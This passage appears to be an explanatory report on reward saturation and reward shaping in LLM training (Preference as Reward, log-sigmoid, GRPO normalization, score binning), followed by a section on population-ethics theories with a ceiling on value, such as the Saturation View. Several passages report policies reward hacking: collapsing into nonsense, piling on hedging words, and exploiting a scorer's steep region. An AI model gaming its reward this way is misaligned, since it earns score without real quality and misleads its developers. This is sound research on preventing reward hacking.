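In one medical training run, 36% of the criteria were saturated at the time of scoring. The researchers had an independent judge model mark each answer from 0 to 1 on a sample of these criteria, and the marks differed in 71% of cases. This suggests that many ties hide differences in quality, though some of the variation may be noise in the judge's marks.

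Splitting the criteria also gives a direct test of whether more variance means more information.

| Reward | Agreement with an independent judge | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 57.7% | 65.9% |
| With finer criteria | 60.8% | 88.9% |
| With shuffled finer criteria | 53.6% | 90.4% |

Coverage measures how often the reward separates answers. The shuffled version separated answers most often but agreed least with the independent judge. Even the properly matched criteria improved agreement by only 3 points.

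In training, splitting saturated criteria helped more than reweighting with the smaller of two models, but not with the larger. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 over four benchmarks with GRPO, 45.3 with reweighting and 47.0 with splitting. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5 with GRPO and 57.3 with either reweighting or splitting. The full method reached 59.1, but it also teaches the policy to meet criteria that none of its answers satisfied.

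### Retrain the scorer on current answers

A developer can also retrain whatever produces the scores. Chen and colleagues train one model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for grading the answers. Alternating between the two tasks on a fixed schedule didn't prevent ties. On 100 test prompts, the share of groups in which every answer got the same score was 32% at step 200 and 44% at step 1,000.

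They therefore switch to rubric training only when a large share of groups stays saturated, and switch back when the rubrics stop improving. They also set aside tied groups whose answers are nearly identical in wording and meaning, since there would be little difference for a better rubric to measure. Their method beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks.

The method's weak point is that its training signal comes from the old scores. For each tied or nearly tied group, it stores the answers with the highest and lowest old scores and rewards new rubrics for widening the gap between them in the same direction. If the old scorer slightly preferred a polished harmful answer, the rubric writer learns to produce rubrics that favor it more strongly. If the scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule picks the "better" answer, and a rubric gets the full reward for scoring that answer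 0.05 higher. The rubric writer could then learn to invent a distinction between two equally good answers.

Collecting fresh labels on the policy's current answers avoids this circularity, and Anthropic's researchers recommended it for their preference models. In *VERA*, 900 comparisons repaired the judge, which suggests that a modest number of labels can be enough. But the labels must come from someone who can see what the old scorer missed. A rater without medical knowledge may also prefer answer E for its calm tone and clear steps, and a reward model retrained on that choice would keep giving E the top score.

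## When is it useful to make rewards level off on purpose?

Some developers deliberately flatten the top of the reward scale, because a learned scorer's highest scores are often its least reliable. This is the opposite of the remedies described so far, which try to recover differences among answers that all score highly.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, looked for the point where scores stop being reliable. They converted the score gap between the policy's answer and one from the starting model into the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer is better, then compared this with a separate judge's verdicts. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, which is a lead of only 1.4 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. Above that, the link weakened.

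Very high scores also cause trouble for PPO's critic. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so large and fast-changing rewards produce large errors, which make the advantages and policy updates erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict, but with their discount factor of 0.999 the bound is one million, which is too loose to explain much. A final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, which is a simpler and more useful limit here. In Fu and colleagues' training runs, the critic's loss was steadier with a bounded reward.

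Even simply capping scores at a fixed number substantially reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also substantially reduced it, and lowered the proxy reward while improving the win rate.

### Preference as Reward

Because the level of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, a fixed ceiling of 5 might be out of reach on one prompt and below the average answer on another. Fu and colleagues avoid this with a method called Preference as Reward (PAR):

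1. The policy answers a prompt, and the reward model gives the answer a score r.
2. The starting model, fine-tuned but not yet trained by reinforcement learning, answers the same prompt and gets a reference score r_ref.
3. PPO receives σ(r − r_ref) as the reward.

The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant, and the sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1. The reward then equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. The method averages over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

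An answer 1 point above the reference gets a reward of 0.731, and an answer 2 points above gets 0.881, a difference of 0.150. Answers 6 and 7 points above get 0.9975 and 0.9991, a difference of 0.0016. So a one-point improvement adds about 96 times less reward between 6 and 7 points than between 1 and 2.

The main experiments used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005. With the levelled-off reward, moving from 1 to 2 points above the reference is then worthwhile if it adds less than 30 to the KL divergence, but moving from 6 to 7 is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.3. With the raw score, any one-point gain would justify an increase of 200, however high the score already was.

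### The Gemma experiment

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 prompts. The reward model was also built on Gemma2-2B and ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a separate test scored out of 10.

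| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the start | Average answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

The policy trained on the raw score had collapsed. When asked to outline a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, one such policy wrote nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens", with technical words scattered through it.

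The table makes PAR's improvement to the best policy a developer could get look larger than it is, because it compares policies at a fixed end point, when the raw-score run was long past its peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR raises the best checkpoint's win rate only slightly. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. When they continued training for a second pass, policies trained with min-max scaling got worse, while those trained with PAR held up. PAR's reward also leveled off while the win rate was still high, so developers can use the plateau as a signal to stop.

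Further tests used a different set of conversations, four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on the raw score led to a collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and PAR prevented it. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score caused no collapse, and PAR made little difference.

The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 using the raw score and ended near 0.62 using PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score ended slightly higher than PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons and needs no reward model, reached about 0.74 with Llama, so a developer may not need a reshaped reward on this kind of data.

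Two of the paper's authors checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's verdicts on a PAR run. They agreed with the judge about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%).

### Clipping and the log-sigmoid transform

Clipping failed completely in the table even though a fixed ceiling helped, probably because this version of clipping kept scores within one standard deviation of their running average. As the policy learned to get higher scores, the average and the range rose together, so the reward had no lasting ceiling. Min-max scaling places each score between the lowest and highest seen so far, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

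The log-sigmoid transform comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start by defining a good answer as one that a person would prefer to a reference answer. The aim of training is then to make the policy answer as the starting policy would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting probability of each answer by the probability that it is good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies starting probabilities by exp(reward/β), so with β = 1 the two match when

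reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability by about 10 relative to the first. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 1.01. The smaller factor seems more sensible because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish a 99% answer from a 99.9% one.

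The table shows how much reward a one-point improvement earns under each scheme, with a fixed ceiling set 5 points above the reference for comparison.

| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Ceiling at 5 | Preference as Reward | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −7 to −6 | 1 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.998 |
| From −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.620 |
| From 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.186 |
| From 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

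The log-sigmoid and PAR rewards are almost the same above the reference but very different below it. PAR has a floor as well as a ceiling, so it barely separates a bad answer from a terrible one, while the log-sigmoid reward keeps falling as answers get worse.

The choice of reference matters a great deal. If it is too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has much to learn, and if it is too high, the transform has almost no effect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the answers' scores. Using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than using the raw score. Subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts.

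In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence. They gave fewer very low-scoring answers and fewer suspiciously high-scoring ones. They also formatted answers as lists and advised users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models favoured.

It isn't clear why the same transform reached only 47.6% in the Gemma experiment. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many strengths of the KL penalty and compared policies at equal distances from the starting policy. Fu and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training, which favours whichever reward moves the policy least. The transformed reward also has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can still earn a large negative reward, which may also have made the critic's training less stable.

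### Does a ceiling conflict with the need for variance?

Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows learning. PAR lowers the variance on purpose, but it does so mostly after the policy's scores have risen well above the reference. When scores vary only a little around some level, the sigmoid multiplies their spread by its slope there, which is p(1 − p) for a reward of p. The slope is 0.25 at the reference, where the policy starts, and 0.0025 at 6 points above it. The same spread of scores therefore produces about 10,000 times less reward variance at the higher level, and by the cube-root bound, the minimum time for a further gain of a given size is about 22 times longer.

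That delay is useful if the scorer is wrong but harmful if it is still right, so the reward should be steep around the policy's current answers and shallow where the scorer becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues tested a sigmoid that breaks this rule. It is three times as steep and centred 3 points above the reference, so its slope is 0.0004 at the reference and 0.75 at its centre. The policy learned slowly at first, then began to exploit the scorer once it reached the steep part.

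PAR follows the rule only roughly. The scores stopped tracking the judge's verdicts at a predicted probability of about 0.8, but PAR's slope there is still 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum. The slope doesn't drop to a tenth of its maximum until 3.6 points above the reference. A curve that flattened sooner might prevent more hacking but would also give up more real improvement, and Fu and colleagues leave the best shape as an open question. If a scorer were reliable at 4 or 5 points above the reference, the curve should level off later.

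A bounded reward also limits how far training can move the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies any answer's probability by at most exp(B/β), so its KL divergence is at most B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this form in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The bound prevents heavy-tailed errors from producing scores large enough to overwhelm the KL penalty. But for PAR, with B = 1 and β = 0.005, the limit is 200, while picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 6. Most of the benefit in the Gemma runs must therefore have come from the flattening slope.

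### What GRPO does to the squeeze

GRPO largely undoes the flattening because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. Suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt that score 0, 1, 2 and 3 points above the reference, and four answers to another that score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above it. Flattening shrinks the gaps between scores much more in the second group, but dividing by each group's spread brings the gaps in both groups back to a similar size.

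| Scores above the reference | Advantages with raw scores | Standard deviation of PAR rewards | Advantages with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0.173 | −1.54, −0.20, +0.66, +1.08 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0.0025 | −1.64, +0.05, +0.68, +0.91 |

PAR shrinks the spread in the higher group to about a seventieth of that in the lower one, but after the division the updates are equally large. PAR still changes how the scores are spaced within a group. In the higher group, the gap between the two best answers shrinks from 0.89 to 0.23, so training pushes less towards the highest-scoring answer and mainly pushes away from the lowest.

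Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's smaller effect under GRPO to the absence of a critic, but the division could also explain it, because it removes most of the braking. Running GRPO with PAR but without the division would help separate the two explanations.

With pass/fail scores, the division cancels the squeeze completely. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This levels off as a prompt gets easier. They prove that it has the same best policy as ordinary training with each success multiplied by

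k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

where p is the success rate of that best policy. With four attempts, the multiplier is 2.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.004 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on hard prompts. But GRPO gives a group scored 0 and 0.004 the same advantages as one scored 0 and 1. The multiplier therefore works under GRPO only if it comes after the division, or if the developer drops the division.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a harmful version of this in language-model agents. The agents received a small, bounded bonus at each step for predictions, on top of the reward for completing the task. When every attempt in a group failed, almost all the variation in reward came from the bonus, and the division enlarged those small differences into full-size advantages. Lowering the bonus's weight made no difference, because the division cancelled the weight.

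Dropping the division also has risks. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, but without the division none did in any of five runs. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that on mathematics problems the division helped most in the middle of training. Its advantage stopped growing late in training, partly because accuracy on the easier problems had reached its ceiling. This suggests that dropping the division at that stage may do less harm, though the study doesn't test this with learned scorers.

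### When equally good answers get different scores

A scorer can also err by giving equally good answers different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. They measure how well a scorer avoids it by its specificity, the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than a tolerance. On their Wimbledon question, Skywork V1 separated 83% of the pairs of right and wrong names but scored only 25% of the equally good pairs within the tolerance. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, higher (−18.8) than Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles (−19.3).

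A scorer can be oversensitive even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. If each level of quality is 1 point above the last and the error is always below half a point, the scorer always orders the levels correctly, but it almost never gives two equally good answers the same score. Training can exploit that difference if the error follows a learnable pattern, such as a preference for a certain tone.

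Treating scores that differ by less than a tolerance ε as equal helps only partly. If errors are spread evenly up to half the gap between levels in either direction, and ε is measured as a fraction of that gap, the scorer separates neighbouring levels with probability 1 − ε²/2 and treats equals as equal with probability ε(2 − ε). The average of the two probabilities is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6. Sorting the scores into bins with boundaries halfway between the levels gets both kinds of comparison right every time.

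In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the model's internal units each time, and measure how much the score moves. From this they calculate the probability that two answers differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. They group the answers so that this probability is above a cut-off for every pair within a group. Each group's reward is a whole number, assigned in order from the lowest group to the highest. The procedure needs no retraining and made GRPO runs about 15% longer.

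For Skywork V1 they used a Δ of 10 points. If the repeated scores hardly moved, seven of the Wimbledon names would fall into two groups:

| Group | Names and raw scores |
|---|---|
| Higher | Djokovic −1.3, Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh −8.2 |
| Lower | Cabal −15.4, Sock −18.8, Farah −19.3, Hingis −21.9 |

The three names in the higher group are all correct, and binning rightly removes the 7-point gap between them. The lower group mixes two doubles champions with two wrong answers. Binning removes the wrong preference for Sock over Farah, but also the correct preference for Cabal over Sock.

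The same trade-off appears on the Ties section of RewardBench 2. For GRM, another reward model, binning raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered the share of good-bad pairs it separated from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42% to 53%, and the share of pairs separated fell only from 99% to 97%. Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for Skywork V1 but not for GRM.

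They also built a reward model with a known flaw by training it on pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the answers differed in whether they followed the instructions, and in the other 20%, they differed in whether they used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores answered a riddle with "casino", then added more and more hedging as training continued. With binned scores, it gave a plain answer and stopped changing. Clipping the most extreme fifth of the scores worked well when 10% of the pairs concerned hedging, but very badly when 20% did. The researchers suggest that clipping can sacrifice the main goal when the flaw affects the scores enough.

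Results with the real reward models are more mixed than the summary "never significantly worse" suggests. On the MATH benchmark, binning raised the score from 39.5 to 45.9 with GRM and a weak KL penalty. The untrained model already scored 47.2, so binning mostly limited how far training lowered the score. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty, binning lowered the average from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three binned runs failed. This drop is statistically insignificant only because the results varied so much.

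Binning rewards suits GRPO better than smoothly compressing them. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can enlarge compressed differences again but can't separate exact ties. Binning also discards real differences between answers in the same bin, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that this may slow learning and lower the best ability a model reaches. Razin and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because the variance in that result includes variance between equally good answers.

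### Which ties are safe?

Ties are right between equally good answers, and reasonable when the scorer can't rank the answers reliably. They can also be right when it can. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that if the reward must stay between 0 and B, the best reward for a given prompt is B for every answer above a quality threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the average quality of answers from the policy trained on that reward. In the burn example, suppose the policy starts out giving all five answers equally often, and a reward of B multiplies an answer's probability by 10 relative to a reward of 0.

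| Reward for the burn answers | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from 0 for E to B for A | 0.72 |
| B for A only, 0 for the rest | 0.75 |
| B for A and B, 0 for the rest | 0.77 |

The reward range is limited, and using part of it to separate A from B does less good than using it to push the policy away from C, D and E. If the multiple were above 17, rewarding A alone would be better. This result assumes that the developer knows the true quality. If a harmful answer wrongly lands above the threshold, it gets the full reward. The researchers use a softened version of the threshold because the exact one can be too restrictive.

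Any ceiling carries a risk because it treats right and wrong preferences alike. Suppose the scorer wrongly places the harmful answer E at 7 points above the reference and A at 6 points above it. With β = 0.1, training on raw scores would multiply the odds of E against A by about 22,000, while training with PAR would raise them by less than 2%. But if the scorer correctly put A ahead by the same margin, PAR would do almost as little to favour A. In both cases the policy roughly keeps its starting balance between A and E, so the tie is safe only if the starting policy rarely gives E.

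A separate scorer for harm can break such a tie, depending on how the developer combines the two scores. Suppose a polished, dangerous answer is 7 points above the reference for helpfulness and 7 points below it for harmlessness, while an ordinary answer equals the reference on both. The raw scores add up to 0 for each answer. The PAR rewards also tie, because 0.999 + 0.001 and 0.5 + 0.5 both equal 1. The log-sigmoid rewards add up to −7.0 for the dangerous answer and −1.4 for the ordinary one, because extra helpfulness above the reference adds almost nothing, while the total keeps falling as harmlessness drops further below the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed the sum to work this way, as an estimate of the log-probability that an answer is good in every respect. The method still depends on a harm scorer that detects the bad advice in answer E.

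## Which theories of value put a ceiling on goodness?

Developers flatten a reward because they distrust the scorer. Some philosophers think goodness itself levels off, so even a perfect measure of it would have a ceiling. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and the simplest one adds up the value of everything an outcome contains. This total has no ceiling, because if every happy life adds the same amount, enough happy lives will exceed any limit. So a theory with a ceiling must let the value something adds depend on what else exists.

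### Wholes and parts

The simplest way to value a life, *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) notes, is to add up the values of its days. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore denied that such sums can be taken for granted. He gives the example of a beautiful object, which has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone doesn't seem to add much value either, since people are often aware of dull things. Yet someone's awareness of the beautiful object is very valuable. Moore calls a whole like this "organic", by which he means only that its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

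Moore insists that the parts keep their own value. When someone admires an object, the object is worth no more than before, and the extra value belongs to the whole that includes both the object and the admiration. Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, focuses on the parts and defines value holism as the view that what a part contributes depends on how it relates to the whole, and in particular on what other parts there are. Not everyone accepts that organic wholes exist, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle.

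One of Chappell's examples is a 25-year-old who can either live to 75 for certain or take a 50/50 gamble between dying at once and living to 125. Both options offer 50 more years on average, so a theory that adds up equally good years ranks them the same. Chappell thinks the certain 50 years are better, because the things that matter most in a life may fit into them. But he thinks extra time can sometimes count for more. One year may be too short to achieve anything of great value, so twenty years could be worth more than twenty times as much if they were enough to raise a family.

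Holism alone therefore doesn't imply a ceiling. Moore thinks a whole can be immensely better than the sum of its parts. Chappell comes closer to a ceiling with a diversity principle, on which things count for less the less distinct they are. Suppose a digital person is about to split into 100 copies. Ninety-five will live through the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. The person can improve either the future that the 95 share or the five different ones. Choosing the five shows a strong commitment to the diversity principle, but Chappell admits that intuitions about such cases are unclear.

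### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics deals with choices that affect how many people will ever live, and how well. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write this as

value = N × Q

where N is the number of people and Q is their average well-being. A hundred people at level 10 are then exactly as good as 200 people at level 5.

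The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to an implication of the total view that he named the Repugnant Conclusion. If lives at level 1 are barely worth living, a world with more than a trillion of them still has a higher total than a world of ten billion people with wonderful lives at level 100. The total view therefore ranks the first world above the second.

Rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape, because Parfit reached the same place from assumptions that seem harmless. The numbers below are invented.

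| World | People | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at level 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at level 10 and 100 at level 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at level 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. It follows that B is better than A. Repeating the two steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than A. Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox.

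Chappell sees two ways for a holist to resist the argument. One is to say that adding good lives can make a world worse. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Thomas Hurka: mediocre paintings can spoil a collection of masterpieces even if none of them is bad. The other is to object when the equalising step replaces varied lives with near-copies. Parfit pictured the enormous population as living on "muzak and potatoes", and Chappell suspects that much of the repugnance comes from the repetition. He finds a huge world of modest but distinctive lives much less repugnant.

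### Extra lives that count for less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the thought that a population increase has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Yew-Kwang Ng explored a view of this kind in 1989. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill give the simplest version as

value = Q × f(N)

where f always rises with the number of people, but more and more slowly, and never passes a certain limit.

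For example, let f(N) = 1 − exp(−N / 10 billion). Ten billion people at level 100 then have a value of 63.2. A population at level 1 can never overtake them, because its value can't exceed 1 however large it is. Doubling a population far below ten billion almost doubles the value, as on the total view. When the population is far above ten billion, f is close to 1, so the value depends almost entirely on the average.

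Diminishing returns alone would not have this effect. The logarithm of N also rises ever more slowly, but it has no upper limit. If f(N) were the logarithm to base 10, the ten billion people at level 100 would have a value of 1,000, and a population at level 1 would overtake them once it exceeded 10^1000 people. That number is absurdly large, but the Repugnant Conclusion requires only that some population size be large enough.

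These views limit how much value additional people can contribute at a given quality of life. Value still rises in proportion to Q, so goodness as a whole has a ceiling only if quality does too. The views have had critics from early on, and *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* argues that Hurka's compromise is no better than the total and average views it was meant to replace.

### Bounded utility

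Gambles give another reason for a ceiling. The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If value has no upper limit, this leads to what Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) calls fanaticism. However good a guaranteed outcome is, any chance of winning a prize, however small, beats it if the prize is good enough.

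A bounded utility function removes this result by setting a maximum value, V_max. If an empty world has a value of 0, a probability p of winning any prize is worth at most p × V_max. A guaranteed outcome B is therefore better than every such gamble when

p < V(B) / V_max

To beat B, a rival prize needs a better than 1% chance if B is worth 1% of the maximum, and a better than 90% chance if B is worth 90%.

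Without a further reason for it, the maximum looks as if it was added just to avoid an unwelcome result. The Saturation View tries to give such a reason. The philosopher William MacAskill developed the view with Christian Tarsney and published a draft through Forethought, a research organisation, in April 2026. The view's central idea is that the number of very different good things to bring about is limited, and that more of the same eventually adds little.

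### How the Saturation View values a world

The theory places every possible type of experience in a landscape. Types differ in qualities such as joy or awe, in complexity and in what the experience is about. Similar types lie close together. How good or bad an experience is for the one who has it, which philosophers call its welfare, isn't part of its type, so two experiences of the same type can differ in welfare. The calculation then has four steps:

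1. Each good experience adds intensity to its own point in the landscape, in proportion to its welfare. It adds less to nearby points and nothing beyond a certain distance.
2. An illumination function φ turns the total intensity at each point into a number between 0 and 1. It rises more and more slowly and gets ever closer to 1.
3. A separate calculation does the same for bad experiences.
4. The value of the world is the total illumination from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

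In symbols,

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s. C(s) sets how much value is available at that point, and its total over the landscape has to be finite.

For example, suppose the landscape has only two regions, each with a maximum value of 1, and experiences in one have no effect on the other. Let the illumination function be 1 − exp(−w), where w is the amount of welfare in the region.

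| Good experience, region 1 | Good experience, region 2 | Bad experience, region 1 | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| 1 unit | 1 unit | 0 | 1.264 |
| 100 units | 0 | 0 | just under 1 |
| 5 units | 5 units | 0 | 1.987 |
| 2 units | 0 | 1 unit | 0.233 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 units | −0.865 |

The worlds in the first two rows have the same total welfare, but spreading it over both regions raises the value by nearly half, because the first unit in a region adds 0.632 and the second adds only 0.233. Even 100 units in one region are worth less than one unit in each of two regions.

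In the fifth row, the theory applies the illumination function separately to total happiness and total suffering, which gives 0.865 − 0.632 = 0.233. Subtracting the suffering from the happiness first would leave one unit, worth 0.632.

The ceiling of 1 applies to each region, while the world as a whole can have any value between −2 and 2, so the theory doesn't rank all outcomes highly. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill concludes that if the theory is right, an ideal future is a very narrow target. Even a future of utter joy and great diversity would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if its experiences covered a small part of the landscape, for instance because they were all human-like.

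The example exaggerates how quickly copies lose value. MacAskill thinks that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first, and that the discount should become noticeable only when near-copies are very numerous. Forethought's draft suggests a function that suits this better:

φ(x) = x / (1 + x^k)^(1/k)

With k = 10, this function is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its ceiling. At its own halfway point, 1 − exp(−w) is already 28% below the line. For populations that are small or varied enough, the theory would then give nearly the same answers as the total view. If two populations cover parts of the landscape that don't overlap, their values add.

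The draft leaves open how to treat suffering. By default, it uses the same illumination function and limits for good and bad. It also discusses setting a larger limit for bad experiences, or none, so that suffering would add up as it does on the total view. Each choice has awkward consequences, which the draft presents as the strongest argument against the theory.

### Keeping barely good experiences from filling the landscape

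A ceiling on each region isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the two-region example, five excellent experiences worth 1 unit of welfare each would give a region the same value as 5,000 barely good ones worth 0.001 each. If barely good experiences could occur everywhere in the landscape, enough of them in every region would bring each one to or near its ceiling.

Forethought therefore adds further commitments. One is that no single experience covers the whole landscape, and another is that better experiences can cover a larger area than barely good ones. The crucial commitment is "low-welfare confinement", the claim that a world of only barely good experiences has a lower ceiling than a world of better ones, however many barely good experiences there are and however they are arranged. This would hold if barely good experiences belonged to a small part of the landscape, or to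 a part with little value available. It would also hold if each of them covered only a tiny area and something limited how widely they could spread.

The draft shows the effect in a toy model with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold clearly good or bad experiences, and the middle cell holds those close to neutral. An experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. An experience in the middle cell affects only that cell. The illumination function is x / (x + 1), which gives 0.5 for an intensity of 1 and 0.75 for an intensity of 3.

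In one example, a corner cell contains good experiences worth 8 units, which add an intensity of 2 to each of four cells. A neighbouring cell on the edge contains 6 units, which add 1 to each of six cells. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so the total illumination is

4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4

Suffering worth 4 units in another corner adds a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 from this world's value and brings it to 2.

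A world of barely good experiences can contribute only to the middle cell, so its value stays below 1. Endless copies of one clearly good type of experience can approach 4 if the type is in a corner and 6 if it is on an edge. A world with all the clearly good types can approach 9, and a world full of varied suffering can approach −9.

Forethought defends low-welfare confinement in two ways. The first uses the landscape to express judgements about which variety is worth having. If a future with nothing wonderful in it seems to fall far short of the best, the landscape should be drawn so that barely good experiences can't fill it. This defence won't persuade anyone who doubts that intuition, because the landscape is drawn to fit it. The second appeals to the experiences themselves. A bicycle ride can be barely enjoyable, but a flash of creative insight always seems to be well above neutral.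 By contrast, few types of experience exist only in barely good forms.

The second defence works better for experiences than for whole lives. A life of great joys and great miseries can be barely worth living overall and still contain a wide range of types of experience. The draft leans towards counting experiences, and so accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which the huge population lives such lives. MacAskill doesn't find that version repugnant. Another reason to count experiences is that a theory that counted whole lives would sometimes favour helping a person with an unusual life over a worse-off person with an ordinary one.

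### The monoculture problem

The main argument for caring about variety compares two futures. In "Variety", a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In "Homogeneity", the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Forethought finds Variety better, yet almost every existing theory of value ranks Homogeneity higher.

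The preference follows from two widely accepted principles. Pareto is the principle that one outcome is better than another if the same people exist in both, nobody is worse off and someone is better off. Anonymity is the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose Variety contains three very different lives at levels 98, 99 and 100.

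1. Raise all three lives to level 100 without making them more alike. By Pareto, this is better than Variety.
2. Replace them with three copies of the life that was already at 100. The levels haven't changed, so by Anonymity this is just as good.
3. The second outcome is Homogeneity, so Homogeneity is better than Variety.

On the Saturation View, the second step fails because the copies cover a smaller range of types than the three different lives. Both principles still hold, but only for comparisons in which the types stay the same. Pareto must be restricted too, because making everyone better off could also make their lives more alike.

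According to the draft, this choice will probably matter if digital minds become possible. People could then search for whichever mind produces the most welfare from given resources and run it as many times as those resources allow, and most theories imply that they should.

MacAskill grants that some readers think Homogeneity is the better future, and he offers them an argument from variety within a life. Suppose someone could live for an extraordinarily long time without getting bored, either having many different wonderful experiences or repeating the single best moment over and over. He thinks most people would choose the varied life. One way of being impartial is to judge an outcome as if one had to live through every life in it. From that standpoint, a preference for variety within a life becomes a preference for variety across lives. This step depends on treating the boundaries between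 people as morally unimportant, which many philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition deny.

Forethought also gives examples other than lives. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If being the first of its kind gives a statue or an expedition special value, it might do the same for an experience.

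MacAskill traces the idea that variety has value to Plato, Aquinas and Leibniz, who used it to explain why God would create so many kinds of being. *Valuing Diversity* treats diversity as a basic standard for judging outcomes, on the same footing as well-being and its fair distribution. MacAskill presents his formal theory of the idea, and its application to the other problems of population ethics, as new.

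### Blocking the two arguments

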